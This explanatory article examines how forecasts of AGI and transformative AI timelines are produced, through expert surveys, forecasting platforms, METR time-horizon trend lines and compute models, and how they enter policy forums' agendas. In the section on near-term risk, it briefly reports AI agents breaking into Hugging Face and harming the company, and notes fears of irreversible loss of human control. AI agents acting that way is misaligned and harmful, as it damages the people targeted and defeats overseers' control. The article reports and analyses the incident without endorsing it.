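# How forecasts of transformative AI timelines shape priorities in policy forums

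## What is being forecast, and how international forums choose their priorities

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies publish estimates of when it might arrive, or when AI might pass some milestone on the way to it, and diplomats and heads of government have begun to hear those estimates in person. The estimates differ widely. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said he would tell European leaders that AI cleverer than people might arrive within 18 months. He took the figure from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, according to Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, a Romanian article that draws on The Telegraph. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update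 Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on a large panel gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence.

Only part of this gap is real disagreement. Hinton was describing something that might happen, while the panel's experts were naming the year by which they thought a demanding milestone was as likely as not to be reached. How much they disagree depends on what each expects to arrive and how likely each thinks it is to arrive early.

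### The milestone

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a study of how ready the European Union is for such systems, uses this as its working definition. It notes that researchers dispute the term, and that some avoid it or prefer "transformative AI". That second term refers to AI's effects on society rather than its abilities, so AI could fit one term without fitting the other. If AGI cost more to run than the workers it could replace, or if regulators kept it out of hospitals and courts, years might pass before the economy changed much. AI that automated only scientific research might transform the economy while remaining worse than people at many ordinary jobs.

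People who use the same term define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has used a definition that also includes general robotics, so a system that did all office work but could not control a robot would meet the first definition but not the second. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* describes it more loosely, as machines with human-like cognitive abilities that can teach themselves, which is too vague to determine whether a forecast has come true.

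Some forecasters have moved to much narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) concerns the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that milestone while AI was still poor at law, management or teaching.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by decades. In the survey that produced the 2050 figure, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030. The panel's superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI. Someone who heard "experts expect it by 2030" in one meeting and "experts expect it by 2050" in another could easily conclude that two groups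 of experts disagreed, even though the same people gave both answers within a few weeks.

Much of the difference comes from the word "every" in the panel's definition. If AI must surpass professionals in every non-physical occupation, AGI arrives only when AI surpasses them in the last one. Another reason is that the benchmark behind the 2030 forecast contains only software tasks, which are easy to check because a program either works or does not. A forecaster can therefore expect very fast progress in programming and still expect AGI to be far away.

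### Timelines as probabilities

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined milestone. For each year, it gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the year when that chance reaches 50%. A timeline counts as short if its median is within about five years, and long if it is more than about fifteen years away.

Speeches and news reports often give only the median, which leaves out most of what a government would want to know. Suppose two forecasters in 2026 both give a median of 2041 for the arrival of AGI. Anna thinks AI lacks one important idea, and that the probability *p* of somebody finding it is the same each year. Her median is fifteen years away, so (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.5 and *p* is about 4.5%. Her chance of arrival within three years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)³, or about 13%. Ben thinks AGI needs a long accumulation of chips,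 electricity and engineering experience. His dates form a bell curve around 2041 with a standard deviation of five years, so his chance of arrival within three years is less than 1%.

| Chance that the milestone has arrived by | 2029 | 2036 | 2041 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 13% | 37% | 50% | 75% |
| Ben | under 1% | 16% | 50% | over 99% |

Anna and Ben give the same answer to a minister who asks for "the date". But if the minister is deciding whether to have an emergency plan ready by 2029, Anna's forecast implies a risk more than ten times as high as Ben's. By the 2050s, Ben is nearly certain that the milestone has come, while Anna still sees a one in four chance that it has not.

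The 18 months and the year 2050 therefore do not strictly contradict each other. Someone whose median is 2050 can still give arrival within 18 months a 1% or even 5% chance. Hinton said "might" without giving a probability, so it is unclear from his remark how far he and the panel disagree about the next two years. The panel's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the midpoint would be later.

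### Near-term risk and present harms

Timelines matter for some of the dangers of AI and hardly at all for others. Present harms are those that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, abusive imagery and job loss. Near-term AI risk means severe harm from advanced AI that might arrive within a few years. The terms are easy to confuse, partly because writers on AI ethics in the 2010s often used "near-term" for biased algorithms and surveillance, and "long-term" for the question of machines that surpass people. As some forecasters came to expect such machines sooner, that question became a near-term one for them, but the older usage continued alongside the new one.

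The UN Security Council has heard about both present and future risks from AI. When it first met on the subject, in 2023, the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* recounts. Taking that warning seriously didn't require a forecast, because governments were already using AI for surveillance. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". How urgent that risk is depends on what future systems will be able to do and how soon. Investigators can count fraud cases and hear from victims, but they have no such record for a loss of control over advanced AI, so anyone ranking it against other problems has to rely on an estimate.

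Some events are both a present harm and a warning about future risks. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and harmed the company. Digi24 reports that Christiano also sees the break-in as a warning, because he thinks a similar failure could one day end in an irreversible loss of human control. A forum could respond to the harm with rules on testing and liability without taking a view on that risk.

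### How an issue reaches an agenda

Forums have limited time, staff and money, so they take up some serious problems and leave out others. Political scientists call this process agenda-setting and have studied it since long before AI became one of the issues.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces one influential account of agenda setting to the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. In that model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. A solution may well be older than the problem people eventually attach it to. John Kingdon, who had studied American health care and transport policy, built on this model in 1984 with his Multiple Streams Framework. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government ought to deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work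 out proposals and criticise one another's. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests.

The streams mostly run separately, but action becomes possible when an issue, a proposal and political will coincide. This period is called a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three streams. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so specialists may need to have a solution ready before policymakers take an interest. They add that many windows open but most close without major change.

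A forecast of transformative AI enters through the problem stream. It can persuade leaders that a problem they had left to their successors is theirs to deal with, but it does not supply a proposal or create a majority for one. The day before the Security Council's September 2026 session, President Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The politics stream in the country that leads the field was running against global controls, however alarming the forecasts the Council heard the next day.

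Kingdon's framework also applies when people can think about the same problem in more than one way, as they can with AI. When EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, they heard from Hinton and from Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. They discussed how Europe could build an AI industry while developing the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). A short timeline gives leaders who fear AI a reason to regulate quickly and leaders who fear dependence on American companies a reason to build quickly, so agreement about the date would not settle which group prevails.

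In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (second edition, 2010; first edition, 1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones look at longer periods and propose a "punctuated equilibrium" model. Decision-makers can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most to specialists and routine, and policy on those issues barely changes. When one of these issues does get their attention, new participants bring new ideas, and policy may change a great deal in a short time. Governments often create new institutions during these periods of rapid change. Baumgartner and Jones later assembled a collection of studies that typically follow an issue or an institution over about 50 years, and they describe the same mixture of long routine and occasional dramatic change.

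*Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, by True, Jones and Baumgartner, attributes the abruptness of the bursts to institutional friction, the resistance that rules and procedures add between a public priority and a policy. They ordered sets of policy data by the amount of friction in the institution that produced them, and found that friction accounted for most of the pattern. Their evidence, like Kingdon's, is largely American, so the finding may not apply to international forums. If it does, forums that need every member's consent should go longer without acting than national legislatures do, and move more sharply when they act.

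### What each forum can decide

The forums that now hear AI forecasts have very unequal powers. Only the UN Security Council can impose obligations on nearly every state, because the UN Charter makes its decisions binding on all UN members. Where it finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, which is perhaps the nearest precedent for a binding rule on dangerous AI. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The veto does not apply to procedural matters, such as putting a subject on the agenda. The Council can therefore discuss AI whenever nine members are willing, but China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, can each block anything stronger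 than a discussion.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on how states should behave are recommendations, but it controls the UN's budget and can set up new bodies. These powers have mattered more for AI than its declarations. In 2025 it created a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

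The European Council consists of the heads of state or government of the 27 EU countries. The EU treaties task it with setting the Union's political direction and priorities, but explicitly bar it from legislating. It usually decides by consensus. Before its request for a law on advanced AI can take effect, the European Commission must draft the law, and ministers and the European Parliament must pass it, often after a year or more of negotiation. The European Council still has considerable influence on the agenda because the Commission seldom ignores a clear request from all the national leaders.

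The G7, a group of rich democracies, and the G20, which adds large emerging economies, have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The country that holds the yearly presidency proposes the topics, and the leaders issue non-binding statements. The forums can still coordinate governments that already intend to act. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

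The priorities of the AI summits depend even more on their hosts. Britain called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. After a second meeting in Seoul, France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. The changing names reflect a shift in emphasis from catastrophic risk towards investment and development. Governments can decline to sign the closing declaration, as Britain and the United States did in Paris.

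Scientific panels do not make decisions, but they affect what the other forums treat as established. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley meeting, gathers the views of experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, as Negele and colleagues note. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created, draws its members from all five UN regions and covers both present harms, such as those to children and human rights, and the future course of the technology. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026 to inform the Geneva dialogue, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments need sound science to regulate AI well but may miss their chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive findings. Forecasts appeal to policymakers largely because they provide some basis for decisions before those findings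 are available.

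## How surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms produce dates

Many dates for AGI come from asking people when they expect it. Whoever runs the exercise decides whom to ask and how to word the milestone, then turns each person's answers into a probability distribution and pools the distributions into one forecast. Any of these steps can move the final date by years, even if nobody's views about AI change.

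Three organisations regularly collect forecasts of AI timelines. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, covers a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions a panel of selected experts. Metaculus takes predictions from anyone, and its forecasts can change daily.

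| Source | Who answered | When | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Same survey | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |
| Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| Portfolio | Same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
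| Forecasting Research Institute | Selected experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | About 1,800 users | 26 October 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 users | 26 October 2026 | "First general AI system" | November 2030 |

### From three answers to a curve

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 1,714 of the respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted scientific work. The resulting date therefore leaves out the years hospitals and firms might take to adopt the machines, and any delay to the research that a war might cause.

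Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of success within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail, to each person's three answers. This shape suits an event that might come soon but might also take a very long time. The curve gives a probability for every future year, including years the respondent never considered. Because the total probability always reaches 100% eventually, the method cannot record a belief that machines will never succeed.

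Grace and colleagues pooled the curves by averaging the respondents' probabilities for each year. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, the headline date. Very different opinions can produce the same average, which would be 10% if every researcher thought the chance was 10%, or if one in ten was certain and the rest ruled it out. The margin of error was smaller in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people answered, not because their individual forecasts had moved closer together.

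The form of the question made a large difference. Among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, the pooled forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in about 2040. Among those given years and asked for probabilities, it reached 50% after 34 years, in about 2057. Perhaps mentioning 50 years in the question makes a wait that long seem normal. The headline date combines both groups, so it depends partly on AI Impacts' decision to divide respondents equally between them.

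AI Impacts also used both forms in 2022, so this effect is unlikely to explain why the date moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and many researchers probably changed their minds. But respondents brought forward their forecasts for the 32 specific, nearer-term tasks included in both surveys by only one year on average, so news that barely changes what people expect soon can apparently change their long-term forecasts by many years.

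### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked another 774 respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Their pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task.

The two milestones are nearly the same. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its questions, so differences in who answered are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

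Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before answering the occupations question, respondents also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. They probably still had that job in mind when they gave a date for all occupations.

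AI Impacts found gaps of more than sixty years between forecasts for automating all tasks and forecasts for automating all occupations in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the December 2024 survey the gap was 56 years, according to Portfolio. The earlier date usually becomes the headline. Grace (2022) announced that year's result in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and acknowledged that leaving out the answers about occupations biased it.

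Another result supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for every task than to the 93 years forecast for every occupation. The support is only modest, because the answers come from the same community of researchers and depend on their sense of how far there is to go.

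The gap is smaller for the early years. The forecast reached 10% in 2027 for every task and in 2037 for every occupation. A government deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival still gets two answers, but they are ten years apart rather than 69.

### The panel's conditional date

The Forecasting Research Institute individually chose its experts, who numbered 339 according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Of the 277 who answered the second round of questions in 2025, 97 were research staff at think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The panel therefore includes many people who study the effects of AI rather than build it.

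When a survey returns to the same people instead of drawing a new sample, any shift in the answers must come from people changing their minds. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

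The institute asked panelists two questions about AGI. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. Then, assuming this would happen, they said when. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

To find the overall chance of AGI by 2050, one has to multiply the two answers:

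P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

On these figures, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Its overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the panel's conditional estimates of 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065 reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the expert with the median answer to one part may not be the expert with the median answer to the other. Suppose three panel members give AGI a 90%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 18%, 40% and 27%, so the median is 27%. Measuring this error for the real forecast would require the panel's individual answers.

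The panel's date also depends on how quickly experts would recognise AGI, since the question is about their agreement. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had already objected to the way it reported a similar forecast, of what panelists would later agree on, and the institute revised its report. If forecasters expect a fifth of a panel to describe progress as rapid, they are predicting a split vote, not a 20% chance of rapid progress.

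The panel's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 are dates for very different milestones. AI Impacts' machines must do physical work and cost less than people, while the panel's AGI needs no robots and can cost up to five times as much as human labour. The harder milestone ought to come later, yet AI Impacts' respondents dated it eight years earlier, or about fifteen years earlier after the correction for the panel's 80%. This may be partly because AI Impacts asked only whether the machines would be feasible, while the panel had to imagine a product on sale that most of its members accepted as AGI. The rest of the gap probably reflects who answered and how AI Impacts pooled the answers more than any evidence about AI.

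### Metaculus

Metaculus scores its users on their accuracy, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. Users set their own probability distribution over dates with a slider and can change it as often as they like. For each question, the site shows a median and the range containing the middle half of the probability.

Its question about "weakly general AI" is really about a list of four tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the question, requires a single system that can:

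- pass for a human in a type of text conversation test
- score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to
- match a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

A typical graduate could do all of this, and a system that did so would not necessarily transform anything. A much more capable system might also fail on a technicality. Its training data must contain no more than nine SAT exams, for example, and companies that train models on much of the public web may find that hard to guarantee.

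The "first general AI system" has to do much more. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, requires it to pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges can send images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. The system also needs the robotic abilities that set Metaculus' definition apart from the expert panel's. A news report that "Metaculus expects AGI" in a certain year could refer to either question, whose medians are now more than three years apart.

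The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved in both directions. On 18 July 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2 May 2027. It moved to 23 June 2028 by 20 June 2026 and to August 2028 by late July, then back to 3 September 2027 by 26 October. Forecasts on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved earlier overall, from July 2032 in August 2025 to November 2030 in October 2026.

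Forecasters changed their minds less than the later date suggests. The milestone had not arrived by June 2026, but the median wait was still about two years, at 24 months compared with about 22 in July 2025. Anna, the forecaster who gives AGI the same chance every year, would also make her median a year later after each year without it. Forecasters changed their minds much more between June and October 2026, when the expected wait fell from 24 months to 10.

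The October forecast also gave a 25% chance that the date would be no later than 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date is possible because the question uses the date a system was first publicly described, even if judges only later find that it met the criteria. Some forecasters may have thought that a company had already announced such a system, and others may not have updated their predictions.

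### Who takes part

People who expect AGI soon may be keener to answer questions about it. In an influential survey from 2012 and 2013, 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, then a specialised field, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the AGI group was also the most eager to take part. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) compared forecasts from people at three 2018 conferences. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two mainstream conferences.

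AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting everyone who published at a set of leading venues, but most of them do not reply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers responded to the 2016 survey, 21% of those contacted. In December 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and had a response rate of 10%. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but nobody can check whether the people who did not respond would have given later dates.

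The mix of countries where respondents studied also matters, especially for a forum that represents the whole world. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. Two equally careful surveys could give different dates simply because one reached more graduates of Asian universities.

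Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the December 2024 survey, because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. These employees know about systems that outsiders have not seen, so including too few of them may make the survey's date too late. But their careers depend on AI's success, which may make them too optimistic. The companies' leaders expect more from AI than most experts do. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

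A small poll with a loose definition can produce much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Each respondent accounts for almost one percentage point, but the definition probably matters more than the sample size, since it does not require AI to surpass people in every occupation, or even in most.

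### Delays and incentives

AI Impacts took about 21 months to publish the answers that researchers gave in December 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon" and defended the method against what she considered misconceptions. The method allows faster publication, since AI Impacts ran its previous survey in October 2023 and had a preprint available by the following January (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

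Delays like this affect the advice governments receive. Negele and colleagues combined surveys, forecasting platforms and models to give European policymakers a plausible window for AGI of 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier. When they stopped collecting material in November 2025, the views that 1,580 researchers had given almost a year earlier were still unavailable.

Even a survey published within weeks can go out of date. For its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of just over three hours for a new model.

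Respondents also have little to gain from being right. Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 until 2047, so a researcher filling in a questionnaire between other tasks has little reason to spend long on it. Metaculus rewards accuracy, which gives its users good reason to think carefully about questions that will be answered soon, but the reward is much weaker for questions that may stay open for decades.

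Metaculus shows users the combined forecast and suggests that those whose predictions are far from it consider what others may have seen. This helps people correct mistakes but also encourages them to copy one another, so a platform with 1,900 forecasters may have far fewer than 1,900 independent opinions. AI Impacts' respondents are less likely to influence one another this way, although they read the same papers and news.

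## How trend lines and models produce dates

Some forecasters start from measurements of what AI systems can already do and calculate when the systems will reach a milestone if progress continues at an assumed pace. Their assumptions are easier to see than those of survey respondents, who can name a year without explaining how they chose it. Anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and repeat the calculation.

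Most of these calculations use measurements by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley. METR estimates each AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It usually finishes them several times faster than the person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human time measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI works.

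### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026, with about four human attempts at a typical task. The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a program that sorts data into categories. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

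METR then runs an AI system six times on each task, and software marks most attempts as successes or failures. Systems generally do worse on longer tasks. METR describes the decline with a curve, in which *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

A higher α means a higher chance of success on tasks of every length, while β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) = α/β. That value of *t* is the 50% time horizon. METR finds the 80% horizon by reading the same curve where *p* is 80%.

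A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot each system's horizon against its release date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon doubles at roughly regular intervals. METR compared possible trends in March 2025 and found that an exponential one fitted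 much better than a linear one. An S-shaped curve also looks exponential in its early part, so the fit cannot rule out a later slowdown.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on which models they include. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, put it at about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. With the new suite, METR (2026) estimated 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. A few weeks later, METR corrected a mistake that had made some recent horizons too long, so 89 days may be slightly too short. Four months is a common estimate between the extremes.

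### Extending the trend to a working month

In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A forecaster might want to know when AI will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. If the trend continues, the calculation is:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

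The target is about 10.4 times the current horizon, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times (log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4). That would take about 10 months if it doubles every 89 days, 13.5 months if it doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from March 2026, AI would reach the target between January 2027 and March 2028.

These dates are for tasks that AI completes half the time. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon was only 3.1 hours. Reaching 167 hours would take almost six doublings, or about 23 months at one doubling every four months.

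| Starting point | 89-day doubling | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, 16 hours | 10 months | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 50% horizon, low estimate of 8.5 hours | 13 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 50% horizon, high estimate of 55 hours | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 80% horizon, 3.1 hours | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |

The low and high estimates are the ends of METR's uncertainty interval for the 50% horizon. People who accept all of METR's data can therefore expect "month-long tasks" in five months or in more than three years, depending on the success rate they require and the period they use to estimate the trend.

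*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses the same 167-hour target. It fits one trend from 2019 and another from 2023, then repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different random samples of the models to get a range of dates. The range shows how much the dates depend on a few exceptional models, but it does not account for errors in METR's tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger. The paper calls its dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

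### How reliable the starting point is

The interval for Mythos Preview is wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for it. To find the point where a system fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and Lee notes that the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

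The figures for how long people take are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR reports that it timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite.

A mistake in the human times may matter less for forecasts than it seems. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such errors. A plausible error affecting all tasks in the same way could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date for month-long tasks by about five months if the horizon doubled every four months. If the doubling time were seven months instead of four, the date would be about ten months later for a target 3.4 doublings away, and the delay would be longer for a more distant target.

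ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which might bias the doubling time. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the real trend would be steeper than it appears.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. METR's curve assumes that every doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead used the data to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress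 between GPT-4 and o1 fell within this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes it harder to assume that the next few doublings will take as long as the last few. The January suite had too few very long tasks to show whether extending the horizon from 16 hours to 167 would be easy or hard.

METR has since added tasks to the suite that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. METR published the new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. The longer tasks make it possible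 to replace a lower bound of 16 hours with a proper estimate, and a new forecast should start from that estimate and its date.

Some forecasters work around the shortage of long tasks by using a more general measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, observes that the 80% horizon has about doubled with each five-point rise in this index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, used a similar index that Anthropic keeps for its own models, and estimated that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is reliable only if a relationship seen on shorter tasks also holds for longer ones.

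### Models that explain the trend

A trend line does not include the causes of progress, so it cannot show what would happen if those causes changed. A shortage of chips or electricity might slow progress, and AI that did useful research might speed it up. Some forecasters therefore build models of these causes.

Ajeya Cotra produced an influential early model in 2020, in a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system by comparing it with "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, or that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, given falling prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.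 The estimates from different anchors varied by many orders of magnitude, so the result depended heavily on how much weight she gave each anchor.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that still centred on computation but let AI contribute to its own development. In the model, as AI took over more research tasks, it sped up work on better chips and algorithms, which led to AI that could take over more tasks. His median estimate of the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them was about three years.

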